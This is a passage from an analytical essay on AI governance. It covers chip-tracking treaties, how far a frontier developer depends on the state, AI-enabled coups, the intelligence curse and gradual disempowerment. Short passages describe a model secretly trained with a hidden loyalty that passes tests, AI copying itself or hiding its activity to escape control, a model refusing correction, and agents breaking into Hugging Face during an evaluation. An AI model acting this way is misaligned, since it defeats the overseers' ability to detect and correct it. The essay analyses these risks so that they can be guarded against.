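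| Tracking new chips | Inspectors at factories; sales only to licensed customers | Tracking from the factory; export controls |
| Limits on research | Companies research under joint rules | A ban on research towards superintelligence, which officials check through interviews and whistleblowers |

Both plans rely mainly on tracking chips to detect cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5% of them, and that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The remaining 1.5% could matter more as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could, after 3.8 years, use them for any training run that would take all its chips today. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, this would take less than two years.

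The AI Futures Project still expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Such a project would need chips for training models, running them and doing experiments, and Alexander says cheap measures could slow technical progress. But the estimate depends heavily on those measures working.

Rising efficiency also explains why Scher and colleagues would restrict research. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under their limit of 10²⁴ in about four years. Ideas are much harder to track than chips, though, because an inspector can count the machines in a building but can't easily tell what a researcher there is thinking about. Whistleblowers could report banned research, but coming forward would be riskier for a Chinese engineer than for an American one.

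Inspection could also expose secrets, one of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also accept that their plan would mean giving up America's technological lead and some of the benefits of better AI, and could create opportunities for authoritarian control.

### Whether a long agreement would last

Alexander thinks a pact that merely held AI back for fifty years would probably fall apart. He points out that Russia suspended its last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023 and that the treaty expired in 2026. It and an earlier pact had lasted a few decades. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty.

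In *Plan A*, companies would therefore move quickly, building AI about as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s and then using it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. This creates a different problem, because each country has less to lose by cheating as the expected end of the agreement approaches. The scenario's solution is to have trustworthy AI systems take over the most dangerous decisions by about 2040, which assumes that the safety research succeeds.

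Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until developers could build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement can last that long. But training an AI model of a given capability has become several times easier every year, unlike building a nuclear bomb.

If *Plan A* failed, both countries would have many more chips and much better models than when they signed, so a new race would start closer to superintelligence. If the draft by Scher and colleagues failed, countries would have older models, would have done less research, and would need time to rebuild their AI industries. That delay might let them negotiate again, unless one of them had been preparing in secret.

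## When the company or the state no longer needs the other

Even if a treaty restrained foreign rivals, supervision could fail at home. The bargain between a state and a frontier developer holds only while each expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it, and that depends on each needing the other. A government also needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which gives those people some influence over it. AI that could do their work might permanently end these dependencies.

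### Whether a company could outgrow the state

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme possibility that AI progress accelerates enough for the first project to build AGI to become a world government in practice. A private company could do this only if its AI did much of the economy's work, its lead lasted, and it used that lead to gain things states now control, such as electricity and armed force. The paper also lists less dramatic possibilities, such as bottlenecks slowing AI down or competitors soon catching up. So far, no company has kept the lead for long without a challenge.

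The leading developers are still small next to the American government. Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year is more than Kenya's government collects, but only about 1.3% of the $5.2 trillion the US federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, it would take a little over six years to match that figure, and would then equal about a sixth of today's American economic output.

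Even a company that rich would need the state's cooperation. Its staff and data centres would be within reach of police and soldiers, and its property rights would depend on courts. Dwarkesh Patel adds that the federal government controls permits for new power stations and decides when to bring antitrust cases. It could also quietly require large technology companies, as a condition of their government contracts, to drop a developer that relies on them for chips and money. Most governments have much weaker powers. Portugal, for example, can block a model from its own market but can't switch off a data centre in Texas.

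These powers become harder to use as the economy depends more on the developer. Suppose a cloud business earns $2 billion of its $200 billion revenue from the military, and officials tell it to stop using the developer's models or lose that work. If the models write and maintain most of its software, the business may well give up the $2 billion. Patel expects many technology companies to face this choice and to drop the government as a customer. A government that ran its own tax collection and cyber defences on the same models would be in a worse position, because shutting the developer down would also shut down much of the government.

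### The East India Company

The East India Company came much closer to outgrowing a state than any AI developer has. It won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. Robert Clive, its governor there, expected a surplus of £1.65 million a year, when the British government's annual revenue was around £10 million. By 1805 the company had more than 150,000 soldiers.

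Clive's surplus never arrived. Wars were expensive, the company's employees enriched themselves, and a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population. In 1772 the company couldn't pay its debts and asked the government for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to start supervising the company, then tightened its control in steps.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million, limited its dividend, made its directors show ministers their letters from India, and created a governor-general |
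| 1784 | Created the Board of Control, which could give the directors orders about government and war |
| 1813 | Ended the company's monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | Closed its remaining trading business but kept it as an administrator, and gave shareholders a fixed 10.5% dividend from Indian taxes |
| 1853 | Replaced the directors' right to choose civil servants with competitive examinations |
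| 1858 | Transferred the government of India and the company's army to the Crown |

The company had influence in London. In 1783 its supporters helped King George III defeat a tougher bill, and the ministers who had proposed it lost office. But its army was thousands of miles from Parliament, while its directors, shareholders and charter were all in Britain. Its officers were British subjects, and the Royal Navy protected its ships. If the company had used its soldiers against the British state, it would have lost nearly everything it had.

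Supervision was much weaker in India. A letter took around six months to arrive, so London often learned of a war after it had begun. The 1784 Act condemned wars of conquest, yet Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered huge territories. The minister who headed the Board of Control supported him at first, but the directors objected to the cost. Wellesley left in 1805, and the company kept most of the land.

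Like the company, an AI developer has managers and owners within the state's reach, but its operations move faster than supervisors can follow. The British case therefore suggests that a developer is unlikely to overthrow its home government but could do a great deal abroad or online before that government reacts. If AI could build and defend its own power plants and chip factories, the developer would no longer need what the state protects and the comparison would no longer hold, but no AI in 2026 is close to being able to do this.

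### How rulers could escape their own checks

A president who wants to ignore an election or a court ruling needs help from many people. Officers have to give illegal orders, soldiers have to obey them, and officials have to keep the government running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could do this work instead, so a small group could seize power without persuading anyone else to help.

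Patel gives two examples of what human refusal has prevented. East German border guards did not shoot at the crowds crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command.

A plot that needs fewer people has fewer ways to fail. Suppose each person a plotter needs has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI cuts the number to 50, the chance is about 60%. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would differ.

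Copies of an AI model don't provide the same protection as a large staff. They may all make the same choice, so a million copies could refuse an illegal order everywhere or nowhere. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways for a group to make sure that they obey:

- A head of state could openly order military AI that follows his instructions even when they break the law.
- Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve him while it behaved normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, they might inherit the hidden loyalty.
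- A few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, planning or weapons design before anyone else had an equivalent.

State supervision can make some of these easier. If officials classify a developer's work as secret, fewer people can notice a hidden loyalty. If officials get the newest models months before the public, an official who wants to misuse them has a head start.

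Nobody has tried such a coup, and armies in 2026 still consist of people. To replace them, a ruler would need reliable robots as well as clever software. But AI might help a ruler long before that by letting a few loyal officials watch everyone else. Patel estimates that having AI examine one image every ten seconds from each of America's roughly 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens per image and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold annually, which would reduce the cost to about $300 million after two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of gathering the video, and prices may not keep falling so fast, but a large government could afford the system even at today's price.

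### Patel's case against a regulator

Patel also worries that rules meant to make AI safe would help a government control what people say and know. He points to terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", which officials could interpret as they liked. They might call a model manipulative for criticising the president's tariffs, a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk for having moral principles of its own. Most people may eventually get their news and advice through AI, so a regulator with these powers could influence public opinion without censoring newspapers.

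He supports this by pointing to other laws that officials have stretched. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators collect records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. The National Security Agency relied on that word to collect the phone records of most Americans, arguing that some of them might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

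The government's use of a 2018 procurement law against Anthropic fits the same pattern, and a federal appeals court accepted the government's broad reading of that law. But this example also weakens Patel's conclusion. The government pressured Anthropic without any AI regulator, so not having one offers little protection. A narrow licensing law might help a company resist. If the law let officials block a model only for measured dangers, such as a specified ability to help make biological weapons, a judge could see that criticism of tariffs was not a legal reason to block it.

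Patel accepts that governments will regulate AI somehow and that rules could help companies avoid a race to cut corners. He says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a future ruler could not misuse. He would rather ban particular harmful uses and pass laws against AI-powered surveillance by the government. Narrow rules like these may not cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

### What could stop a seizure of power

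Having several developers gives some protection, because engineers at one company can test a competitor's model for hidden loyalties, and a plotter at one company would not have the only powerful AI. Competition does less to restrain the government, which can turn to another supplier when one refuses. Patel expects that if the leading companies refuse to help with surveillance, another company will have a model good enough for the job within about a year.

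Bostrom's double veto has a related weakness, because it does nothing if the company and its government agree. If a president and a chief executive planned to take power together, each would have a veto, but neither would want to use it.

Courts can act against both the company and the state. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and he gave them back. But courts have no army. Their orders work because officials and soldiers would hesitate to follow a president who defied the courts, and AI could remove that hesitation. Courts are also slow, and a coup may be over in days.

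Carl Shulman, interviewed by Rob Wiblin in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, says that democracies usually avoid coups because each side expects to do better under the rules than by breaking them, and because soldiers may refuse to join in. He wants military AI to be able to refuse too, by rejecting unconstitutional orders, and independent auditors to confirm that it would. Changing the AI's instructions to reject such orders would require broad agreement, perhaps a supermajority. Shulman compares this with the Federal Election Commission, whose members come from both main American parties. He also suggests very fast judicial review, and more frequent elections if technology starts changing ten or a hundred times as fast.

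OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, so outsiders can look for rules that favour a particular politician. But outsiders can't tell from these documents whether a company trained its models as described, and Anthropic's document does not cover some of its specialised models. A military version might follow different rules that no voter had seen. The best time to set limits on such models is before the armed forces depend on them, since a ruler who already has obedient machines has little reason to accept a law that makes them less obedient.

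### The intelligence curse

Citizens could lose their influence even if nobody seized power illegally. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people produce profits and taxes, and can threaten those in charge by voting or rebelling. If AI did all the work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies and would gain nothing from educating their citizens or keeping them healthy.

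Drago and Laine's model is the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to stay poor and badly governed. An oil state can sell its oil without a skilled population, so schools bring its rulers no extra money. Drago and Laine suggest watching where a government's revenue comes from. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so by this measure the curse has not begun.

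Oil leads to different results in different countries. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two countries that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

| Country | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

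An autocrat ruled each country for most of this time. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend on the public when they fear for their survival. Oman's sultan fought a serious rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, while Equatorial Guinea's ruler could keep the money among a small group. This explanation makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because AI surveillance might remove the fear of rebellion that benefited ordinary Omanis.

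The wider evidence on whether oil wealth weakens democracy is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that it did not generally make countries less democratic. Prichard, Salardi and Segal, in *ICTD Research In Brief 12*, reached the opposite conclusion after repeating earlier tests with better data on government revenue. Norway remains a healthy democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found oil. A country with strong institutions may therefore resist the intelligence curse for a long time, even if the oil states are a fair warning to countries with weaker institutions.

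Unlike the owner of an oil field or a copper mine, an AI developer has to keep improving its models to keep its customers. Competition may push down prices, and with them the profits that a government hopes to tax. Lower prices help people who buy AI but don't make anyone need their labour. If developers earn little, the money may go to the owners of land, chips and power stations, whom the state can tax instead.

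Voting is a better reason for hope. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. But workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, while the owners of AI companies don't expect to become unemployed clerks. Drago and Laine think that states which tax AI heavily to support their citizens could fall behind states that don't. They want people to own and control their own AI systems, and better defences against AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralise the technology. Licensing that left a few companies in charge of all capable AI would protect against some disasters but make it harder for people to own such systems themselves.

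### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that relies less on selfish rulers. In their account, people could lose control of society through a long series of sensible decisions. A company might replace managers with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because that is faster and cheaper. Each step may improve services, and people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power.

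Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people more because they can't function without human workers than because people deliberately guide them by voting and shopping. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If wages fell towards zero, most people would have less money to spend, less power to strike and less to offer the state. These losses would reinforce one another, since companies that gained wealth could use it to influence laws and public opinion.

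*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or public payments but can't change where society is going. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to interpret the law and advise them on what to do about it. In the harsher one, AI activities drive up the price of land and energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

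State supervision could survive all of this. Like Parliament and the East India Company, a government and a developer might have no reason to overturn an arrangement that didn't serve the people living under it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks such forecasts leave out politics. He thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People organise, fight over new technology and change their minds, so trends can stop or reverse. They also act on what they expect, as when a rumour about a bank leads customers to withdraw their savings and the bank fails as a result. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

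This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and answer that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. But they say little about when resistance might succeed. Past movements won concessions largely because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fire. A protest movement therefore has a much better chance if it forms before AI replaces those workers and soldiers. Jedlička's point about expectations makes an early movement more likely, though he doesn't estimate how likely.

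### AI that obeys neither side

A government and a developer could also both lose control to the AI itself. The double veto helps against this only before they deploy a system, because a veto can only block a decision that people still have to make. Once a model is running, it might copy itself to other machines or hide what it is doing. People who control the data centres could still cut the power. But if banks, hospitals and the army relied on the model, cutting the power could itself cause a disaster, and officials might wait too long to do it.

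Even before a model is put to use, giving both the company and a government agency a veto may be little better than giving one to either alone. If each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if both relied on the same tests, a model that behaved well only during tests would pass both reviews, and the chance of both missing the flaw could be close to 20%. The vetoes also need to cover experiments inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had decided whether to release them.

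Protecting people from rulers who misuse AI can conflict with protecting them from AI itself. A model with firm principles of its own might refuse to join a coup, but it might also refuse correction when its principles were wrong. Patel acknowledges that people can disagree about whether the same behavior is virtuous or misaligned. One way to reduce the conflict is to let a model decline an order but not resist being switched off or retrained. That would stop it taking part in a crime, but a ruler who controlled its training could then retrain it to obey, so outside control over training would still be necessary.

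### One central project or several companies

Much of this depends on how many organisations build frontier AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares a single Western project with several. The table lists the paper's main considerations and adds a separate row for loss of control.

| Danger | One central project | Several supervised companies |
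|---|---|---|
| Western developers cut corners to beat one another | Lower, though teams inside the project may compete | Higher, but regulation can limit it, and companies may also compete to be safe |
| A race with China | Unclear: pooled chips could give a bigger lead and more time to pause, but China might centralise too | Unclear: the lead may be smaller, but there is less to provoke a response |
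| Theft of a model | Fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them, but stronger and earlier attacks | More systems to guard, though the state can demand or provide high security |
| A small group seizes power | Higher: no competitor to expose it, and close ties to the government | Lower: more independent experts, and wider access to advanced AI |
| AI escapes control | Fewer separate attempts, but everything depends on one team | More attempts, any of which could go wrong |

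For the last row, suppose each of four companies independently has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A single project would be less likely to build such an AI even if its risk were three times that of any one company, or 15%. This advantage would shrink if all four companies used the same flawed methods, because their failures would tend to happen together.

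Forethought is very unsure whether a single project would be better than several, but guesses that it would probably do more harm because it would concentrate so much power. The project's designers could let outside companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it to lobby politicians. But a powerful project might later ignore these policies. A company with real competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, and that pressure is harder to abolish than a policy.

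That guess relies heavily on the supervisor. Several companies are better than a single project if regulation can stop them from racing carelessly, which American law does not yet do. A single project looks better to someone who thinks careless racing is likely to cause a loss of control and a dictatorship is less likely. More evidence about how hard advanced AI is to control would help settle the matter, but the companies still hold most of it.

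Another Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively recommends a single project that belongs to several democracies. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres.

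These shutdown switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. But half of the data centres would be on American soil, where American soldiers could guard the buildings while engineers disconnected the switches. The other members would then have to rely on the data centres in their own countries and on the parts of the model they held, which would protect them only if nobody had already copied the whole model.
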